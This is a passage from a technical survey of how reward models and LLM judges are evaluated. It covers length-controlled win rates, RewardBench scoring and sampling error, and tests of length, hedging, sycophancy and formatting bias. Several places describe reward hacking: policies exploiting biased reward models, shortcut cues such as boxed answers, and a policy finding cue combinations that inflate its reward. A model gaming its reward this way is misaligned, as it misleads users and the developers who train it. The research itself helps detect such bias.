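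The regression also cannot separate the model term from the effect of length when a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every instruction. The standard deviation of the length difference is then small, the tanh function is close to 1 throughout, and the data determine only the sum of the model term and φ. A sum of 0.2 could mean −0.4 for the model and 0.6 for length, which gives a corrected win rate of 40%, or 0.2 for the model and nothing for length, which gives 55%. Regularisation favours the second reading, but that preference is the designers' choice, and the verdicts cannot confirm it.

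A possible example comes from Hu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions within set word limits and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Word limit | Average length (words) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
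| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Up to 800 words, the correction works as intended, reducing a range of about 50 points to about 10. In the last row, the raw rate falls by four points and the corrected rate by 18. Hu and colleagues think that very long answers become less coherent, which would justify some decline. But answers of over 900 words can rarely be compared with baseline answers of the same length, so the corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect.

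### Whether longer answers deserve to win

Hu and colleagues make the fullest argument against the correction. They divide quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information, and they treat quality as growing with the sum of the two. They measure information as conditional entropy, which is higher for less predictable text. Because this measure rises with word count, they conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through information. On this view, correcting for length discards a real component of quality.

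Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information because irrelevant facts can be as unpredictable as relevant ones. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 fill answers with broad, unrelated details, those answers lost heavily to ordinary ones with similar entropy. The researchers attributed the losses to low desirability.

Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline instead of the statistics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote reference answers in each of the five length ranges above, and the judge compares a policy's answer with the reference from the same range. They then asked 25 people who work with language models to compare answers using both the ordinary baseline and the length-matched one. The table gives percentage win rates for GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The judge's figures are for the ordinary baseline.

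| Prompt to GPT-4 | People, ordinary baseline | People, baseline of similar length | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

Hu and colleagues find that the length-controlled rate differs from the human rate by 24, 7 and 17 points, while the raw rate is within about 5 points in all three cases. They conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable.

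A defender of length control can reply that the first column is the wrong standard, because the people judging saw answers of unequal length, which may have influenced their choices. The length-controlled rate is meant to predict the result at equal length, and the second column comes closer to that. Compared with the second column, the length-controlled rate is off by about 6, 2 and 10 points, and the raw rate by about 14, 10 and 11.

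The reply is less convincing for the other two policies in the study. When Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B gave concise answers, people preferred them to a baseline of similar length only 7% and 9% of the time. The length-controlled rates of 26% and 31% were much too high, and the raw rates of 11% and 13% were much closer. The length-controlled rate is closer than the raw rate to the length-matched human rate in six of the nine combinations of policy and prompt.

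The last row of the table supports Hu and colleagues' objection more directly. People preferred the answers written under the third prompt 58.9% of the time even when the baseline answers were about as long, but the length-controlled rate was 49.4%, which shows no advantage over ordinary answers. The correction probably removed a real improvement. AdapAlpaca is also imperfect, because its length ranges are 200 words wide and a word limit may affect how well GPT-4 writes.

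Length control has a practical justification that doesn't depend on these figures. Users who want more detail can ask for it, so there is little reason for a ranking of policies to depend on how much each one writes by default. Dubois and colleagues similarly say that users think of a benchmark as a test of the model and not of the prompt. The argument works for ranking policies by capability. It is weaker when a reward model scores an individual answer, because what matters then is whether that answer contains the information the user needs.

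Matching lengths can also show how much of an improvement is due to length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of Tülu 2 before and after DPO, which lengthened the answers from about 190 words to about 275. Raw win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against baselines of similar length, so length probably accounted for less than a third of each gain.

### Fitting the regression to a reward model's choices

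Dubois and colleagues suggest that others try their correction in RLHF. The simplest way is to replace the judge with a reward model. For each instruction, the policy wins if the reward model scores its answer higher than the baseline's, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. This produces a length-controlled ranking of policies according to that reward model.

With labelled pairs, the regression can describe the reward model itself. Let q be 1 if answer A is the chosen response and −1 if it is the rejected one, and let d be the standardised length difference between A and B. Then

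$$P(\text{reward model prefers } A) = \sigma(c\,q + k\,d)$$

where c is the effect of content and k the effect of length. The two coefficients play the same roles as the content and style effects calculated from RM-Bench's accuracies, but the regression uses the actual length of every answer instead of three style categories. Extra terms could cover headings, lists or tone. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's open-source ranking code, includes an example of a style-controlled fit that researchers could adapt.

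Suppose c is 0.7 and k is 0.6. The reward model would be right in 67% of pairs of equal length, 79% of pairs where the chosen response is one standard deviation longer, and 52% of pairs where it is one standard deviation shorter. If the chosen response is usually longer in a test set, the reward model would look better than it is, and setting d to zero would correct for that. A negative k would indicate a preference for short answers.

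The meaning of k depends on the data. On ordinary preference pairs, a positive k may partly reflect the useful information in longer answers. Hu and colleagues found that all ten reward models they tested scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest on average, its ordinary answers lower, and its concise answers lowest, but it's impossible to tell from those scores alone how much of the preference was justified. RM-Bench is better suited to the regression because length is nearly unrelated to the label across its nine pairings. On that benchmark, k would mainly reflect how the reward model responds to style, though it would also reflect the information that GPT-4o removed when it shortened the answers.

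A reward model with a corrected accuracy of 67% would still have a length effect of 0.6. Best-of-N sampling and PPO would use its uncorrected scores for the policy's answers, including the part that comes from length, unless the developer also changes the reward.

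## Scoring, chance levels and sampling error

In RM-Bench and the first RewardBench, a reward model succeeds when it scores the chosen response above one rejected response. In most of RewardBench 2, it has to score the chosen response above three rejected ones, so an accuracy of 73% is much further above chance there than on the first version. Many of these test sets are small, so a gap of several points between two models may be due to sampling error.

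### One right answer among four

A reward model that scores answers at random gets 50% on the pairs that Lambert and colleagues built for the first RewardBench, but 25% when it has to pick the one right answer out of four. Malik and colleagues chose the four-answer format partly because the lower chance level leaves more room to tell models apart.

The format is also stricter. If the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, a reward model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would win all three with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

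The three comparisons for each prompt are not independent, because they all involve the same chosen response. A reward model that underrates this response is likely to lose several comparisons at once. This concentrates its failures on fewer prompts, so the share of prompts it gets completely right is higher than the cube of its pairwise accuracy. For example, a model that scores at random wins each comparison half the time, and the cube of that would be 12.5%. It actually gets 25% of prompts completely right, because each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest.

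A pairwise accuracy of 90% is compatible with any best-of-four accuracy from 70% (no prompt has more than one failure) to 90% (failures always come in threes). For a more precise estimate, assume that the scores of chosen and rejected responses follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the chosen responses' curve lies μ standard deviations higher. If p is the pairwise accuracy, then

$$\text{best-of-four accuracy} = \int \varphi(t-\mu)\,\Phi(t)^3\,dt, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

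where φ is the density of the standard normal curve. For p = 0.9, this gives 78%.

Results on RMB, a benchmark with both formats, fit the normal-curve estimate better than the independence assumed by the cube rule. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. On helpfulness prompts, it picked the best of two answers 80.0% of the time and the best of three 68.2% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, accuracy on three answers would be 64%, while the normal-curve model predicts 69%. On harmlessness prompts, accuracy fell from 74.5% with two answers to 62.5% with three, where independence predicts 55% and the normal-curve model predicts 61%. In *RM-OPD* (2026), LLM judges also scored 12 to 22 points lower on RMB's best-of-N items than on its pairs.

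### The 20-point fall from RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Malik and colleagues present this as evidence that the new benchmark is harder, but the change of format could explain much of the drop. The table applies both predictions to three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and to INF-ORM. Ghazaryan and Dönmez list INF-ORM's self-reported RewardBench score as 95.0%.

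| Reward model | RewardBench | Predicted: independent comparisons | Predicted: shared chosen response | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B, Tülu data | 78.8 | 48.9 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 8B, Tülu and Skywork data | 83.7 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu and Skywork data | 88.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 76.5 |

The change of format is enough to explain the whole fall in the two Tülu models' scores. INF-ORM scores about 12 points below the normal-curve prediction. Harder prompts could explain this gap, but they should have lowered the Tülu models' scores too. INF-ORM's result also fits the suspicion that outside developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench.

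These predictions are rough because the two benchmarks cover different subjects, each overall score mixes easy and hard subsets, and one of RewardBench 2's six domains doesn't use the best-of-four rule. A cleaner test would score RewardBench 2 by comparing each chosen response with one rejected response at a time.

### Scoring questions with several right answers

That domain is Ties, where a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Choosing one as the single best would reward an arbitrary preference. Malik and colleagues instead combine two conditions in a weighted score. The first is that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second compares the lead of right answers over wrong ones with the spread among the right answers:

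$$\min(\text{right}) - \max(\text{wrong}) \;>\; \max(\text{right}) - \min(\text{right})$$

Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, violet 4.2 and brown 3.9, and scores the other colours of the rainbow between red and violet. All the right answers score higher than brown, so the model meets the first condition. It fails the second because violet leads brown by only 0.3 points, while red leads violet by 0.8. If brown scored 3.0, violet would lead it by 1.2 and the model would meet both conditions.

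The second condition matters for PPO. Red and violet are both correct answers, but with β = 0.5, a gap of 0.8 points means that training multiplies the ratio of red's probability to violet's by about five.

The first condition is much stricter than best-of-four. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, random scoring has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking every right answer above every wrong one. Results vary widely with the training data. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4% on Ties after training on the Tülu preference data, 56.0% after training on Skywork's, and 87.6% after training on both.

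### Results by domain

These are some of the best results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025, in per cent. Asterisks mark LLM judges.

| Model | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 86.7 | 90.9 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 77.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
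| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4.1* | 73.4 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.2 | 39.7 | 72.3 |

Every model was weakest at precise instruction following. The 17 ordinary reward models in the paper's main table scored between 35.0% and 45.0%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. A typical constraint is to answer without using the letter u. A short program can check this perfectly, but an ordinary reward model has to produce a score without working through the text letter by letter. General quality also does little to identify the correct answer, because the same language model wrote all four answers to each prompt.

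Scores have risen since. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the 84.1% mentioned earlier for its Llama-based model, and Wang and colleagues list 78.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the same series. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report 86.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an LLM judge with specially developed instructions, but they left out Ties and tested on only part of the other domains, so it is unclear which system leads.

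Scores on precise instruction following have also improved, though unevenly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 64.1% for a Skywork reward model and 81.9% for an LLM judge that applies learned scoring criteria.

### How researchers score LLM judges

An ordinary reward model scores each answer without seeing the others. Malik and colleagues tried two methods to get comparable results from LLM judges. In the ranking method, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. In the rating method, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated answer counts as its choice. For each judge, they reported the result from whichever method worked better.

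The ranking method gives the judge information that an ordinary reward model lacks. If three answers discuss the aftermath of the atomic bombings and one discusses the arguments for and against them, the contrast may help the judge identify what the user asked. Reporting the better of two results also favours the judges slightly, because one method will sometimes score higher by luck.

Under the rating method, judges often gave several answers the same rating, so Malik and colleagues awarded half a point when the right answer tied for first with one other, a third when it tied with two, and a quarter when all four were equal. A judge that rated every answer 8 would score 25%, the same as guessing. Coarse ratings may help on Ties, however, because a judge that gives every right answer a 10 shows no spread among them. API providers' safety filters may also have blocked some requests in the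 Safety domain, which would affect judges run through an API but not reward models that researchers run themselves.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than any of this. Yue and colleagues used some of the labelled cases from each domain to develop written guidance for judges, then tested it on the rest. The guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's five-domain average from 68.3% to 86.8% without any change to the model. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 76.1% on precise instructions and from 68.0% to 96.4% on safety.

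Some of the safety gain may come from learning the benchmark's refusal policy, since people disagree about what a model should refuse. Extra guidance can also lower scores. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote its own criteria for each question before judging. A judge's score therefore depends on its prompt as well as the model, and may be much higher or lower with a different prompt.

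### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of the prompts its makers could have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. For n independent prompts and an accuracy of p, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

RM-Bench's chat domain has 129 prompts. At an accuracy of 50%, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/129) ≈ 0.086, or about 9 points either way. An observed accuracy of 50% is thus compatible with true values from about 41% to 59%. The same calculation for some typical results on RewardBench 2 gives narrower intervals:

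| Domain | Prompts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 160 | 42% | ±7.6 points |
| Maths | 183 | 70% | ±6.6 points |
| Factuality | 475 | 75% | ±3.9 points |
| Focus | 495 | 90% | ±2.6 points |

Halving a confidence interval takes four times as many prompts, and using some of the prompts for development widens it. Yue and colleagues used 100 of the 160 precise-instruction prompts to develop their guidance, which left 60 for the test, so the interval around their 76.1% is about ±11 points. Averaging three runs only reduced the randomness in the judge's answers, since every run used the same prompts. The 31-point gain is still far too large to be sampling error.

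Two models tested on the same prompts are easier to compare than these intervals suggest, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 160 prompts, only model A is right on 20 and only model B is right on 12. A leads by 5 points, but the 95% interval for the difference is about ±7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Treating the two results as independent would widen the interval to about ±11 points.

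RewardBench 2's overall score gives each domain the same weight, so one precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. This makes the overall score less precise than one would expect from 1,865 prompts. If the Ties score has the same sampling error as an ordinary accuracy, the interval around the best models' averages is about ±2 points. The four highest averages in Malik and colleagues' results were between 76.5% and 77.2%, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

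Sampling error also excludes differences between training runs. Malik and colleagues list two Llama-based reward models trained on the same data with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and their average scores are 72.9% and 71.9%.

### Style variants are not extra prompts

RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each prompt, so its chat domain has 1,161 comparisons. With that number, the formula would give an interval of about ±3 points at 50% accuracy, which is too narrow because the nine comparisons all concern the same question and the same planted error. A reward model that hasn't learned the relevant fact is likely to fail several of them.

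If each prompt contributes m comparisons and their results have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent comparisons is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation is 0.5, the 1,161 chat comparisons give as much information as about 232 independent ones, and the interval is about ±6 points. If the correlation is 1, they give no more information than the original 129.

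The same problem affects Hard accuracy, which uses three of each prompt's nine comparisons. For chat, the formula gives about ±5 points if the 387 Hard comparisons are independent and ±7 if their correlation is 0.5. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling prompts, each with all its comparisons, and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

### Failures that an average hides

Even a precisely measured average can be a poor guide to which reward model to use. Gemini 2.5 Flash and QRM-Gemma-2-27B differ by only half a point overall, but Gemini scores 18 points higher on following precise instructions and QRM-Gemma scores 13 points higher on factuality. Of the two, QRM-Gemma is therefore the better choice for catching false statements, and Gemini is better for enforcing formatting rules.

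The choice of training data can produce the same pattern. Malik and colleagues built two reward models from Tülu 8B. The one trained on Tülu preference data averaged 63.5%, and the one trained on Skywork's data averaged 66.7%. The first scored higher on factuality (74.3% against 62.9%), while the second scored higher on Focus (93.7% against 71.3%).

Averaging over several benchmarks can hide even larger gaps. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, the judge with learned criteria averages 87.2% over three benchmarks and the Skywork reward model averages 90.3%, but on RewardBench 2's Safety domain the judge scores 72.4% and the reward model 96.7%.

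## Changing one surface feature at a time

A low benchmark score in one domain doesn't show which feature of the answers caused the reward model's errors. To find out, researchers change one surface feature of an answer, keep its correctness fixed, and check whether the answer's score or ranking changes. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, and other tests vary hedging, flattery, typing errors and many other features.

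Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that such a test has to separate two kinds of failure. In one of their examples, an answer gives the square root of 36 as 7 and claims that 7 times 7 is 36. An evaluator that prefers this to the correct answer has made a judgement error, because it missed the false arithmetic. An evaluator that picks the correct answer at first, but switches when the wrong one is reworded to sound more confident, has a judgement bias.

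Researchers can edit one answer in a pair to test whether the feature itself affects the reward model's score. They can also edit both answers, which largely cancels out that effect, to test whether the model still scores the answer with better content higher after a change that shouldn't matter.

### Lengthening a correct answer

*One Bias After Another* tests length on grade-school maths problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one wrong solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same result. These longer versions averaged 477 words. Five reward models compared the wrong solution with each version of the correct one. The table shows the percentage of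 comparisons in which they chose the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

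DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. It still has the highest accuracy in the verbose column, because the correct solutions there were also the longer ones.

The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was longer. The AllenAI model, which Malik and colleagues trained, preferred the wrong solution on 19% of problems when the correct one was concise and on 44% when it was verbose. All four still chose the verbose correct solution more often than not, so the evidence that they overcorrected for length is the drop in accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to training data curated to remove a preference for long answers, but they did not train a comparison model without the curation.

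The result seems to contradict RM-Bench, where the same three Skywork models did better when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. But the two tests change length differently. RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries that leave out steps, while the verbose solutions here add padding to solutions that were already complete. A reward model that gives lower scores to answers with missing steps and to answers with padding would produce both results.

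Other measurements from the same paper suggest that the newer models don't penalise length in general. Their scores on RewardBench 2 answers correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. When they scored 64 sampled solutions to each maths problem, the average correlation between score and length within a problem was between −0.02 and 0.03. The overcorrection therefore looks like a penalty on heavy padding, which is rare in ordinary samples.

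Many users would welcome a mild penalty on padding, and the researchers object only when verbosity makes a wrong answer win. Some of the drop could also come from mistakes in the longer rewrites, since the researchers describe checking only the original solutions.

### Hedging, flattery and answer order

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer to a multiple-choice question. They argue that a reward model which knows the subject should rank the four possible answers like this:

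$$r(\text{direct, correct}) \ge r(\text{hedged, correct}) \ge r(\text{hedged, wrong}) \ge r(\text{direct, wrong})$$

None of the five models reliably scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. A policy trained on such scores would receive more reward for stating a guess as fact than for admitting doubt.

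The sycophancy test adds "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message, and leaves the answers unchanged. It uses only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so lack of knowledge can't explain a switch to the user's wrong answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a correct suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
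| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

An ideal model would score 0 and 100 in these columns. The AllenAI model defers to the user most clearly, agreeing almost always when the user is right and more than half the time when the user is wrong. DeBERTa is harder to interpret. It abandoned the right answer 40% of the time even when the user suggested that answer, so extra text in the prompt evidently disrupts its ranking regardless of any tendency to defer.

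The order of the options in a question also affected all five models. When the question listed them in a sentence, DeBERTa did better if the correct option came last, and the newer models did better if it came first. The size of the effect depended on the subject. For the Llama-based Skywork model, moving the correct option changed accuracy by 24.3 points on maths questions and not at all on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

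The researchers also looked for a preference for the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical an answer was of that model compared with the others:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}(s_p)$$

Here s is the log-probability a model assigns to an answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between Δs and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

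This is weaker evidence than the other results because nobody edited the answers. Text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability may be better on average. The reward models also didn't consistently favour their own base model's style. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.06 for Qwen3-8B and 0.17 for a Llama model.

### Removing one direction from the hidden state

Before it produces a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, h. The researchers averaged the hidden states of verbose correct solutions and of concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. The result is a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every hidden state before the final scoring step:

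$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

No retraining is necessary. They found a direction for hedging in the same way. The table gives the effects in percentage points, where 0 means no bias. The length gap is accuracy with the verbose correct solution minus accuracy with the concise one. The hedging penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Length gap: before | After | Hedging penalty: before | After |
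|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

Removing either direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. Removing directions for answer order also helped, but only for some of the models.

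Better results on the padded solutions did not always come with better selection among ordinary ones. When each reward model picked the best of 64 sampled maths solutions, removing a length direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the others' by at most 0.2 points. This fits the view that overcorrection matters mainly for heavily padded answers.

The same method did not work for sycophancy. In the AllenAI model, removing the direction for agreement increased agreement with wrong suggestions on maths questions from 76% to 89%. On questions the model had originally got wrong, acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. The researchers conclude that agreeing with the user and recognising a correct answer are entangled in the hidden state.

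They put model-specific style in the same resistant group, but the evidence for that is weaker. They trained a linear classifier to detect each bias in the hidden states and measured the chance that it would rank a positive example above a negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing one direction lowered this figure from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style and from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length, so the style signal ended up at least as close to chance as the length signal.

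### Rewording both answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of answers from the first RewardBench and applies 28 transformations that should leave the ranking unchanged. It usually transforms both answers in the same way. For example, putting quotation marks around one answer might justify a lower score, but putting them around both gives no reason to reverse the ranking.

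| Type of transformation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of a text; spaces around punctuation; a random web address at the end |
| Natural variation | Paraphrase; translation into Spanish and back; typing errors; one deleted word |
| Aimed at one subject | Renamed variables in code; swapped answer formats in maths; jailbreak prompts in safety |

They tested ten leading reward models: seven that output scores and three language models that choose between two answers. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of transformation, often to below 50% on the more adversarial ones. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place among the seven on 18 of the 28 transformations, so small changes in wording may alter the RewardBench ranking.

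Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model of their own and give its accuracy for each section of RewardBench:

| Section | Original (%) | Transformed (%) | Drop (points) | Drop from paraphrasing alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |

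Outside safety, paraphrasing did much less damage than the other transformations, some of which are deliberate traps. In one, every line of the correct program ends with the comment "bad" and every line of the faulty one with "good". Another disguises the prompt with a simple cipher. A reward model may fail the cipher test because it cannot decode the question, which has little to do with style.

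The maths result is the most direct evidence of a learned shortcut. In RewardBench, every correct maths solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. It had apparently been using the box to identify some of the correct solutions.

Paraphrasing may have removed a similar clue. A single Llama model rewrote both answers, which would have weakened the signs of which model originally wrote each one. Part of the drop in Chat accuracy could therefore be due to inflated accuracy on the original answers rather than errors caused by the paraphrasing.

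The drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings changed. If a transformation turns eight correct rankings in 100 into wrong ones and corrects three others, accuracy falls by five points although 11 rankings changed. Some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the reward model's scores drastically, which could still destabilise PPO.

### Surface cues beyond length

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 biases. Seven concern the superficial quality of an answer, and the rest concern the surrounding context, the order of the answers, and cues about gender or race. They illustrate each bias with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The examples below show each of the seven superficial cues added to the wrong answer, 0.11.

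| Cue | The wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Length | Mentions a detailed examination of the decimal values |
| Authority | Cites volume 4 of a book on numeric hierarchy |
| Formatting | Adds a bold heading and puts the false claim in bold |
| Assertiveness | Begins with "Undoubtedly" |
| Sycophancy | Tells a user who believes the false claim that they are right |
| Sentiment | Describes the false result as wonderful and exciting |
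| Concreteness | Adds decimal places and a precise difference |

For each bias, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences and added the corresponding cue. They then used a strong language model to check the edited pairs and discarded those in which the better answer had changed. To separate bias from error, they counted a bias only when the evaluator had ranked the original pair correctly.

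Counting only the pairs an evaluator judged correctly before the edit removes its wrong answers, but keeps those it got right by chance. Suppose an evaluator judges 60 of 100 pairs reliably and picks at random on the other 40. It gets about 80 right, 20 of them by chance. If any edit, even a neutral one, makes it pick at random again on those 20, about ten will flip, and the evaluator will appear biased on 12.5% of the 80 pairs. Comparing the result with a neutral edit of similar size would show how many flips happen without a cue.

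Liu and colleagues, whose BIASREDUCER paper introduced Arena-StyleConflict, also ran their five unedited reward models on JudgeBiasBench. The models averaged 67.0%, and their order was very different from that on the tests of length and formatting:

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard (%) | Arena-StyleConflict (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
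| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 |

InternLM2-7B was the most accurate of the five models on pairs where people had preferred the shorter, plainer answer, but the least accurate on JudgeBiasBench. Resistance to length and Markdown evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to other cues. However, these figures are plain accuracies, so they include the judgement errors that Zhou and colleagues' own measure excludes.

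### Opposite biases in one average

An average over several biases can be close to neutral because biases in opposite directions cancel. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on pairs of sentences that continue the same text, one with a stereotype and the other with its opposite. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 chose the anti-stereotypical sentence 49% of the time overall, close to the neutral 50%, but 36% of the time for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

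A model's score on the first RewardBench predicts some of these biases better than others. Across 24 models, those with higher scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52) more. For gender the correlation was −0.37, which is not statistically significant. The positive correlations may not reflect reward-model quality, because they disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same base-model family.

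### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit to one feature often changes another. Even replacing a pronoun can require a different verb form, as it did in 34 of the 240 pairs in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's comparisons of gendered and neutral pronouns ("was" became "were"). Reward models scored these pairs differently from the rest when the neutral pronoun was compared with the female one.

Edits written by a language model are harder to control. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal edit as the answer that would have been written if one attribute had been different and everything else about how it was produced had stayed the same. Nobody can generate that answer, so they ask a language model to change one attribute and alter the others as little as possible. They acknowledge that other attributes may change too, as when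 a clearer answer also becomes longer.

The cue can also carry meaning. "I'm not entirely sure" helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer. A citation makes an answer more useful if the source exists and supports the claim, and less trustworthy if it doesn't. In the concreteness example from JudgeBiasBench, the added detail wrongly gives the difference between 0.110 and 0.90 as 0.20. An evaluator has more reason to reject that answer than the wrong answer without the detail, so the test may underestimate the appeal of precise-looking numbers.

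Testing cues one at a time can also miss biases that only matter together. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 0.7 points on content, and a reward model adds 0.4 for neat formatting and 0.4 for a confident tone. Adding either cue to the wrong answer leaves the correct one ahead by 0.3, so neither test changes the ranking. With both cues, the wrong answer wins by 0.1. Seven cues, each present or absent, make 128 combinations, which is too many to test at 500 pairs each, but a policy in training can find the ones that raise its reward by trial and error.

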